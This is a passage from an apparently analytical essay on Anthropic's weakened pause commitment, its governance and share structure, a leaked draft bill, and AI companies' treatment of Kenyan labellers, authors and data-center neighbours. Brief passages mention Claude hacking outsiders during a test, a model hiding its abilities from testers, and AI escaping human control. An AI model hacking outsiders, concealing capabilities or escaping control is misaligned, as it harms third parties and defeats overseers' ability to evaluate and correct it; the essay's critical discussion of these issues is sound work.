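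These are good reasons to expect that the old policy would eventually have stopped Anthropic, but they are less convincing as reasons to drop it, since the policy was meant to stop a company that lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's best defence is that the realistic alternative was to keep the promise on paper and define the higher levels so leniently that it always passed, which would have been worse. Anthropic considered this and rejected it as contrary to the policy's spirit, a more honest choice than many companies would have made.

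Whether the change wronged anyone depends on what people were entitled to expect. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the new version, points out that earlier versions said Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". People who read the policy carefully had therefore been warned, but a recruit or lawmaker who heard only that Anthropic had promised to pause had not. A promise to pause that lapses when rivals race is also of little use, because competition is the main reason a company would want to break it.

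According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some observers concluded that any lab's safety commitments are now worthless, and asked why another company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. By provoking this reaction, the change hurts Anthropic's own strategy, which depends on rivals taking such promises seriously.

Anthropic does fairly well on openness. It announced the change, published both texts and listed what had failed. Critics have a better complaint about earlier revisions. They say Anthropic quietly dropped a promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic also put three more versions into effect between April 2 and May 26, 2026. Some of those changes may be trivial, but it is hard to rely on a text that changes about once a month.

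The loss of the pause clause may soon matter. Version 3.0 has a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR's October estimate was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. The estimate uses a later baseline, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has reached this threshold, but the company may not be far away. Once it gets there, it plans to log all critical development work, attempt ambitious security projects and submit its risk reports to outside review. Under the much higher industry-wide standard, developers would need a strong argument that even teams backed by powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet that standard alone, and its own plan for this threshold doesn't require it to stop if it fails to.

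### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop

If the policy no longer forces Anthropic to pause, the decision to pause falls to the people who run the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust influences who those people are, because it appoints most of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees can also remove the directors they appoint.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They receive advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but they could stop a dangerous release only by acting through directors. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

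Shortly before the listing, directors chosen by the trust did not hold a majority on the board. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had appointed each director. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had not yet filled a seat that became vacant in May. The other three seats were held by Dario Amodei, who is the chief executive, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. The chief executive normally breaks ties, so in early October the trust's three directors could not have outvoted the others even by voting together.

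The four current trustees, who choose their own successors, are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the group a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair. The trustees would notice if executives misled them about money or politics, but they would probably need outside help to judge whether a model was hiding its abilities from testers.

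The public offering added a new centre of power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders. The company now has five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, and the founders | 49.9 percent on general matters | Yes |
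| F | The founders' jointly owned company (one share) | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how long the founders' control lasts. Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, but could give away 98 percent and still keep a say in how the Class F share votes. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears only when fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's share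 has no expiry date, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave.

Legal scholars disagree about how much the trust protects the public. John Morley, a Yale law professor who helped design it, has written that trustees, like directors, must use their powers to make the company combine profit with its mission. But only the company and large, long-standing shareholders have the right to enforce the trust, so the public could not sue trustees for neglecting its interests. By contrast, OpenAI's charity answers to two state attorneys general, who forced it to change its plans. Roberto Tallarita fears that founders and employees could ally against the trustees, and Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that those two groups together can overrule the trust.

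In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Tallarita discussed the arrangement as an experiment in corporate governance. Its results are not yet known. The founders' share should make it easier to resist investors who want faster releases. It offers no protection if the founders themselves want to go too fast, and the trust has not yet overruled them in public.

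### The MisAnthropic Statement

The three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement* makes other accusations besides the charges about weakened pledges and self-serving lobbying. Its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, and reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

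The charge about self-improving AI has good support. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The Center for AI Safety made the same point in its announcement, which Constantin summarises. Anthropic could answer that every frontier developer is doing this and that it wants a legal speed limit for all of them. That would explain the apparent contradiction, but only if premises 1 and 2 of the scaling argument are true.

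The claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is half right. Removing the promise to pause seriously weakened them, but Anthropic announced the change on its own website. The complaint about branding is harder to assess, because a company that takes real precautions will advertise them. The advertising becomes unfair when it continues after the company has dropped the precaution, though investors, at least, could read about the risks in the prospectus.

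The signers say they singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". They accuse it of hypocrisy but never claim that its models are more dangerous than OpenAI's or Google's, so a reader could agree with them fully and still prefer that Anthropic lead the field.

Besides the safety campaigners and accelerationists, the signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. Most of them have no special knowledge of Anthropic. A few, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, may have commercial reasons to dislike it. The moral philosophers are more interesting, since the statement is largely about an end that supposedly excuses the means. They include Jeff McMahan, who has written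 extensively on when killing in war is justified, and Peter Railton, a leading consequentialist. Their signatures suggest that someone can reject Anthropic's reasoning without rejecting consequentialism.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains "true to our vision" of AI that puts safety and people at the centre. Amodei had given a much more detailed defence in October, in reply to a single critic.

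### Nine criticisms and nine sacrifices

Nathan Calvin, an advocate who investigates AI companies, asked what Anthropic even is and listed nine things it had recently done. Mowshowitz reproduces the list and Amodei's reply.

Four items concern growth: Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, reported that Claude now leads 26 percent of its AI development tasks, and spent heavily on compute to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his September call for slower progress. That is a fair reply to the charge that he called for slower progress and then acted against it. But the work on chips and research continues, so the question is what Anthropic has done about it since September.

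Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. He also objected that it was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI published a similar second policy in May 2026. New laws may explain both companies' documents, but if the race to the top leads rivals to copy Anthropic's good practices, they could copy its loopholes too.

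Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the other three better, and took responsibility for them:

- The company wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back.
- After the White House's superintelligence accords, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place".
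- It gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law and make it hard for the government to block a model.

The remark about second place is the most revealing of these, and is nearly the opposite of what Moskovitz and Gwern thought they had heard. Amodei regretted how Anthropic handled it, but he evidently stands by a milder version of the remark, since he wrote in the same reply that the race to the top works far better when the company practising it "is at the frontier".

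Against these he set his own nine costly decisions from the past year, which he said "far outweigh" Calvin's list. They vary a lot as evidence:

| Amodei's example | What limits it as evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law | The law gives nobody the power to stop a release, though Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version |
| Strict biological safeguards | Very little: they annoy legitimate customers, and rivals exploit this |
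| Delaying the release of Mythos | The delay affected customers, not Anthropic's own research |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | An essay is cheap, and the draft bill fell short of it |
| The clash with the Defense Department | It concerned how the military uses AI, not how fast AI improves |
| Supporting export controls on chips | They also hold back Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead of China |
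| Detailed safety reports | Anthropic writes most of them about itself |
| Giving about 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | The fund is Anthropic's own |

The clash with the Defense Department is probably the best example of Anthropic choosing its principles over money. The company refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. On August 27, 2026, a federal court ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic could not have counted on that ruling when it refused. The stock gift is also large, with 846.8 million shares worth about $70 billion at the offering price.

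Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions had a substantial cost and doesn't consider any of them a nefarious scheme, but thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. A bigger problem is that the two lists cover different things. Calvin's is mostly about how fast Anthropic develops AI and what could make it stop, while Amodei's is about who may use the finished models, what the law should require, and who gets the money. A company could make all nine sacrifices and still build dangerous systems as quickly as it can. By October, Amodei could show that Anthropic would give up sales for safety, but he listed nothing that had slowed its research. The six-week training delay and the 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November do involve research speed, though both are short.

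### The draft bill

The bill on Calvin's list became public in mid-October, after Anthropic shared it confidentially with a few congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Under the bill, the outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Aviation regulators, whom Amodei held up in June as an example to follow, can ground an unsafe aircraft without first persuading a judge.

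Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, goes through the reply point by point:

- **State law.** Cimino said that federal law should override state law only narrowly and in exchange for a very strong national standard, and that Anthropic would rewrite the section. Mowshowitz answered that the draft did not contain such a standard.
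- **Blocking models.** Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, while preventing the government from abusing the power. Mowshowitz thinks officials must be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters can't be undone. He adds that the evaluator, whom the lab would choose, might be the government's only source of information from inside it.
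- **Risk thresholds.** Cimino said that the draft took its definition of catastrophic risk from California law, and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it.

Cimino also said that the draft left out Amodei's ideas on pacing because they were too new to put into legal language. This is plausible, because the company circulated the draft in September, the same month as the essay. But Mowshowitz is right that lawmakers treat a company's draft as an opening bid, so a weak draft can make Congress think it needs to demand less.

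According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on December 7 that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his staff had gone beyond their task and that he had not read it. This makes it less likely that he was being deliberately hypocritical, but the episode is still worrying on the third part of the test, which concerns who decides and how openly. Anthropic considers its technology a threat to humanity, yet it gave Congress a proposal for regulating that technology that its chief executive had not checked. Outsiders found the problems only because someone leaked the proposal.

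The bill also fits a pattern in Anthropic's lobbying. In 2024 the company opposed a part of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, that would have let the state act against a developer before any harm occurred. The governor vetoed that bill. Critics call such lobbying self-serving, and Anthropic does benefit when the state intervenes late. Its November outline for federal law was much closer to what the critics wanted, so public criticism seems to influence the company.

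### Where Anthropic drifted and where it didn't

Most of what people dislike about Anthropic's growth comes from its original plan, not from mission drift. The company set out to build large models, sell access to them and use its position to influence others, and an enormous public offering is a sign that it succeeded. The protesters who want a ban on self-improving AI would have had the same objection in 2021. If they are right, Anthropic has stuck to a bad plan, and returning to its founding principles would not help.

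Financial need doesn't fully explain Anthropic's pace either. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It wants more because it chose to commit several times that amount to suppliers of computing power in order to stay ahead. That choice fits the strategy Anthropic has always described, though some of its early supporters may have thought they were backing a different one.

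The pause commitment is different because it set a limit on the strategy. In 2023, one answer to people who doubted that a safety company should join the race was that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer continue safely. Since February 2026, the answer has been that it might stop, depending on its own judgement and on what its rivals do. Anthropic can argue that its purpose is the same and that pausing unilaterally no longer serves it, and this may be true. But the strongest evidence of drift in its record is that it dropped a specific commitment, largely for competitive reasons, before the commitment had required it to give anything up.

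On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety. This was close to the old commitment, which had been part of company policy until nine months earlier, with a rule for when it applied.

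## Whether AI companies exploit workers, authors and communities

A company that relies on premise 4 of the scaling argument must keep its promises and must not wrong anyone in ways the end can't excuse. Most of the people who say AI companies exploit them object to low pay, the copying of their books, or a data center near their homes, and never relied on a company's founding mission.

### What makes a deal exploitative

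The philosopher Alan Wertheimer's theory of exploitation is about price. Suppose a woman in Nairobi would label text for any wage above $1 an hour, and a company would pay up to $20 an hour if it had to. Any wage in between leaves both better off and determines how they split the $19 gain. Wertheimer compares her wage with what she would earn in a hypothetical competitive market, where many employers wanted her work. If she would earn $4 in that market, but the company pays her $1.50 because she has no other offers, it exploits her even though she agreed to the job and gains from it.

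Kuyumcuoğlu points out in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that this test covers only the deal itself, not how well off each side is otherwise. Ruth Sample, another philosopher, finds the standard conservative. Where most people are desperate for work, even a perfectly competitive market can produce a wage too low to live on.

Kantians judge exploitation more by respect than by price, because they think the wrong lies in using a person merely as a means. On this view, an employer can pay the market wage and still exploit a worker, for example by exposing him to a serious injury it could easily have prevented. The employer takes advantage of the worker's need for money and ignores what the job does to him.

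On structural accounts, whether a deal is exploitative depends on what happened before it. Hillel Steiner argued that exploitation begins with an earlier injustice, which leaves its victim with less to bargain with than he should have had. Anyone who then hires him cheaply profits from that injustice, even if they didn't cause it. This explains why using cheap labour in a country that others impoverished seems suspect, but it also implies that most people who buy coffee or T-shirts are exploiters.

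### How a deal can be worse than no deal

If the worker gains from the deal, it is hard to explain why the employer does anything wrong. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* discusses this puzzle, known as the non-worseness problem. Applied to OpenAI's contract workers in Kenya, it goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI had no duty to give anyone in Nairobi work, so it could permissibly have left these people with their next best option.
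2. Low-paid work was better for them than that option, and better for OpenAI too.
3. If it is permissible to leave people alone, it can't be wrong to offer them something they prefer, as long as nobody else suffers.
4. So the low-paid work was not wrong.

Defenders of sweatshops argue in much the same way. They stress that the workers chose their jobs and had no similar source of income (Barnes 2013, *Exploitation as a Path to Development*).

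Matt Zwolinski suggests on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that the puzzle may show that neglect is worse than we thought, not that exploitation is better. In that case, step 1 is mistaken, and rich companies that never hire anyone in poor countries also deserve some blame.

A more convincing reply rejects step 3. Nobody has to run into a burning building to save strangers. But suppose a man does run in, finds two children, and could carry both out as easily as one. He can't justify leaving the second child behind by saying that he didn't have to go in. Saving only one child is better than saving none, but it is wrong, even though staying outside would have been permissible. So a choice can be wrong despite being better than a permissible one, if a much better choice would have required very little extra sacrifice. To apply this to an AI company, we need to find out how much it would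 cost to treat people fairly.

*Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* adds that we should sometimes allow a wrong to do more good. Even though an employer is wrong to pay so little for labelling work, a government may therefore be right not to ban it, because a ban would leave the workers poorer.

*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* is more favourable to employers. It argues that people in typical cases of exploitation validly consent, and that if valid consent makes a deal permissible, many of these cases aren't wrong. But consent covers only what a person understood and could refuse. A worker who agrees to read unpleasant text has not agreed to do it without limits or proper counselling.

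### The argument of *Empire of AI*

Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* makes the broadest version of the charge. The climate outlet Drilled summarises its thesis as being that AI is a colonial project, built like older empires on the extraction of labour, energy, minerals, land and water. With the addition of Hao's views on what AI is for, the argument has five premises:

1. AI companies need huge quantities of other people's resources, including their writing and their work.
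2. They take much of this from people who are in no position to refuse or to bargain.
3. The wealth and power that result go mainly to the companies.
4. The companies excuse all this with a civilising mission, in which a good empire must win so that a bad one doesn't.
5. The mission is no excuse, because useful AI doesn't require extraction on this scale.

The fourth premise describes a version of the scaling argument. According to LatinAmerican Post's *Latin America Watches AI's Empire Extract Power, Data, And Water*, Hao traces how the bad empire OpenAI set itself against was first Google and later China. The threat changed but the conclusion that OpenAI had to hurry did not, which is suspicious. Still, both rivals were real, and a convenient argument can be sound. Civilising missions deserve distrust because the people they were supposed to help usually had no say and often ended up worse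 off. So the test of an AI company's mission is what happened to the people who supplied the labour, text and land.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Hao prefers specialised systems such as AlphaFold, but these can't do most of what people use general models for. But her argument doesn't need so strong a premise. A company might need a general model and still not need to underpay the people who label its data. If the mission doesn't require the terms the company imposed, it can't excuse them.

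Hao grants that AI companies don't use the open violence of historical empires. This difference is big enough to make the label "empire" a poor guide to how bad any particular practice is.

### Data workers in Kenya

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text from the open internet, and the model sometimes produced violent or sexual text. To build a filter, OpenAI needed people to label examples, so in late 2021 it signed three contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya. Perrigo (2023) investigated the work for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

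About three dozen people read graphic descriptions of such things as child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home $1.32 to $1.44 of that after tax, and senior staff took home up to $2. The juniors' basic salary was about $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was so explicit. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, but the comparison isn't exact because a minimum wage normally applies before tax.

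All four workers said that the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions of a scene that he had read. Richard Mathenge, who spent months on the same work, later spoke to TIME under his own name. Sama disputes several of the details:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages to label in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
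| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

Sama also said the $12.50 had to cover its other costs, such as buildings and managers. It would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74.

OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It said its "previous understanding" was that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure. This suggests that OpenAI relied on Sama's assurances without checking them closely.

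In February 2022 Sama also began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, and that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months earlier than planned. Most of the labellers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers explained that they wanted to protect staff from such material, the staff answered that the job was "a way to provide for our families".

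That answer is good evidence that the workers consented to the job and preferred it to their alternatives, but it doesn't show that they consented to the conditions. If their account of the counselling is right, they accepted a known danger in return for protection they mostly didn't get.

The pay wasn't clearly exploitative by Wertheimer's test. It was close to the local minimum for office work, and the bonus added about 40 percent to the basic salary. A competitive market would presumably pay extra for work that causes nightmares, but nobody knows how much. Sama is more responsible for the pay than OpenAI, because OpenAI was spending six to nine times what the workers took home. The Kantian charge is better supported, because both companies knew the text was disturbing and neither made sure that the people reading it got the help they needed.

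OpenAI's spokesperson answered TIME partly by restating the company's mission, and called the classification of harmful material "a necessary step" towards safer tools. Labelling probably was necessary, since the filter had to learn from examples, but the low wage was not. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work, so paying the workers an extra $10 an hour would have cost about $160,000, plus any taxes. It would have raised the junior labellers' take-home pay to more than seven times what it was. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, over 6,000 times as much as the raise would have cost. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $160,000 on computing power about every four minutes.

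The sum grows when a company employs many more people, but it is still small compared with the cost of computing. A raise of $10 an hour for 50,000 full-time labellers, each working 2,000 hours a year, would cost $1 billion a year. By late 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, so the raise would add about 2.5 percent to that bill.

Economists often object that higher wages lead employers to hire fewer people. This is a serious worry for a clothing factory with thin margins, because a large raise might close it. It is less serious for AI labs, because labellers' pay is a small part of their budgets, although labs may replace many labellers with AI whatever they pay.

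TIME's figures cover three dozen people in 2021 and 2022, so they can't show what labellers earn now. OpenAI did not disclose which outsourcing firms it used, so outsiders found it hard to check the working conditions. A lab that wants to answer the charge of exploitation could publish the lowest wage its contractors pay, limit exposure to disturbing material, and let an independent auditor talk to the staff.

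### Authors and pirated books

Authors differ from the labellers because no company offered them a deal, so there is no price to which Wertheimer's test could apply. The non-worseness argument doesn't help the companies, since an author gains nothing when a company trains on a book without telling anyone. The author's complaint is closer to that of someone whose property was used without asking. Whether it succeeds depends on whether authors have a right to refuse.

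In the United States, the legal answer depends on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider factors including what the copy is for and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

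Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the agreement on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). It covers 482,460 works and pays about $3,000 for each, before lawyers' fees and costs. Where an author and a publisher both own rights, they share the money. The payment is four times the usual legal minimum of $750, though a court can award up to $150,000 per work. By April, owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

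The settlement's list of books leaves out those without an American copyright registration from around the time of publication. Several Italian publishers were among those who objected to the list's limits. Owners of the omitted works keep their right to sue, but without timely registration they generally can't claim the fixed damages that made this case so expensive for Anthropic. The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated copies of the listed books. Some objectors wanted it to delete its models too, or to credit its sources, but the judge said those demands went beyond what this case could deliver.

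Press reports often describe the payment as compensation for training. The Associated Press article *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), for example, states that Anthropic used the pirated copies to train Claude. But Anthropic told the court that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of the two collections. If that is true, the piracy contributed little directly to the products that pay for Anthropic's mission, which makes it even harder to excuse as a means to that mission.

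Anthropic didn't need to pirate the books in any case. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), Alsup wrote that Anthropic "could have purchased or otherwise accessed lawfully" the books it pirated. At $30 each, one copy of every book on the settlement list would have cost about $14.5 million, roughly a hundredth of the settlement. That would have been a real expense for a start-up that had raised $124 million in 2021, and buying all the millions of books it downloaded would have cost far more. But Anthropic could have started with fewer books, and it later bought and scanned printed ones.

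#### Whether training needs permission

Training on books that a company has bought is harder to judge. The author still hasn't consented, and one retail sale is little payment for a use that may help a model compete with the author. But a general model needs enormous amounts of text, with millions of owners. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in support of fair use in the New York cases against OpenAI, Sag (2026) argues that licensing "at internet scale is impossible". Some publishers do sell licences to AI companies, but Sag contends that the companies are paying for access or to avoid a lawsuit, and that these deals don't prove a wider market exists.

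This is convincing for web pages and forum posts, but much less so for books. In the Anthropic case, the settlement administrator sent notices that apparently reached owners of 99.5 percent of the listed works. The administrator's total costs, including handling claims, were an estimated $15 million. This shows that an AI company could have found these authors and asked them, although the same effort would not work for the whole internet, because registered books are the easiest works to trace.

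Courts have not agreed on what the law requires. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another Californian judge also ruled for the AI company in June 2025, largely because the authors had offered weak evidence of harm to their sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both Californian decisions depended on their own facts. On September 29, 2026, in the first appeals ruling on AI training, a court in Philadelphia rejected a fair use defence. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the defendant, Ross Intelligence, had copied Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to build a rival search tool. The tool did not generate text, so the ruling may have little bearing on chatbots. Even some authors disliked the decision, which Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson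 Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls a disservice to fair use.

The most important American case is now in New York, where the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and by November he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The federal government supports the companies' fair use defense (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

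German courts have been harder on AI companies. In July 2026 a Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), the court found that both Suno's training in America and the music it produced in Germany infringed copyright. GEMA had already won a case against OpenAI over song lyrics, but neither judgment is final.

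In November, an adviser to the European Union's highest court took a milder view of training in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He thought the court should not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. In case the court did answer them, Szpunar (2026) argued in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that copying for training does not unreasonably harm the owners of the works. He was stricter about chatbots that fetch news articles to answer a question. AFP's *Google Gemini May Break Press Copyright Rules* (2026) reports that he thought these could infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. The court doesn't have to follow his advice.

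Even a complete legal victory would not settle what the companies owe authors morally, because legal rules also depend on how easily courts can apply them. But the legal uncertainty about training counts in the companies' favour, since reasonable judges disagree about whether authors have the right at stake. Anthropic cannot cite similar uncertainty to excuse its pirate library. It paid for the library only after authors sued, and the payment equalled about two weeks of its recent spending on compute.

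### People who live near data centers

People who live near a data center have usually made no deal with the company that uses it, so noise and fumes are better described as harms the company imposes on them than as exploitation. But the structural account of exploitation fits when a company chooses a town because its residents are too poor or too badly represented to object.

A large data center needs so much electricity that the local utility may have to build new lines and power plants. If the utility spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay part of it. Some companies also generate power on site. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI ran gas turbines, whose exhaust contributes to smog, before it had air-pollution permits for them. The company maintained that temporary turbines didn't need permits.

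#### Hao's water figure

The best-known dispute over local effects is about water, which many data centers use for cooling. In *Empire of AI*, Hao wrote that a data center Google proposed in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C., questioned the number. Hao (2025) then found that the Chilean government document behind it labelled residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres (1,000 litres each).

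The proposed data center could draw up to 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. The 88,000 or so residents used 5.10 billion litres in 2019, so the correct ratio of the data center's maximum use to theirs is about 1.05. The original figure implied that each resident used about a sixth of a litre a day in total. Hao took full responsibility and acknowledged that a sense-check would have caught the error.

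Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the ratio much lower still, at about 0.22, and calculates that the data center would use only 3 percent of the water in the area's municipal system. The remaining gap exists mainly because Hao uses the most water that Google could legally take. Hao says she did this because researchers don't agree on how much to discount the maximum, and because companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did when it sought a 48 percent increase for three data centers in Spain.

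Residents deciding whether to accept a data center should know the maximum, because that is what they would be agreeing to. Masley's lower figure is probably a better estimate of what would actually happen, so it is better for judging how much harm the project would do.

Hao also corrected the book's estimate that AI worldwide could "consume" between 1.1 and 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, changing "consume" to "use". The difference matters because much of the water that power plants and cooling systems take in flows back afterwards.

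Masley, quoted in Willison (2025), calculates that all U.S. data centers, including those unrelated to AI, consumed about 0.2 percent of the country's fresh water in 2023. This is a good answer to the claim that AI is draining the country, but a small national average can hide a serious local problem. In Quilicura, near Santiago, data centers have drawn cooling water from wetlands and affected the whole ecosystem, according to a scholar who worked with residents and spoke to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*. This is one side's account, but it rightly focuses on the state of a particular wetland.

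The corrected figures considerably weaken Hao's case on water, but they don't affect her evidence about Kenyan workers, which comes from a different investigation.

#### Consent and compensation

Residents can't each veto a data center, so the nearest thing to consent is a decision by a local government or a direct vote. On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley argues that data centers don't use an especially large amount of resources and that their critics leave out context. Some voters may well have believed exaggerated figures, but people are entitled to refuse a noisy industrial site nearby even when it uses little water. A company that thinks they are mistaken can try to persuade them.

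An AI company can also offer nearby residents more. If it set aside 1 percent of the $38 billion that a one-gigawatt data center costs up front, it could pay $38,000 to each of 10,000 nearby households. It could instead pay for the new power lines, so that nobody else's bill rises, or use a cooling system that needs less water but more electricity. These measures would raise the cost of building AI slightly, but the company could still pursue its mission. If the residents still voted no, the company could build somewhere else.

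## Whether the benefits can outweigh risks imposed on everyone

Premise 5 of the scaling argument is that the expected good outweighs the harm and the risk. Even if it does, the companies may still need permission to risk other people's lives. A town can vote against a data center and send the project somewhere else, but nobody can opt out of the risk that an AI system escapes human control, because a disaster on that scale would reach people who have never used AI or lived near a lab.

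### The cost of delay

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, gives the most detailed account of the benefits. It argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that many came late because nobody had the idea sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. If a lack of ingenuity is the main thing slowing biology, millions of AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

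Amodei's central prediction, quoted in Lockwood's published notes on his essay, is that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He also hopes for less poverty and better government. He concedes that cells take time to grow and clinical trials take years, so the cures would not all arrive at once.

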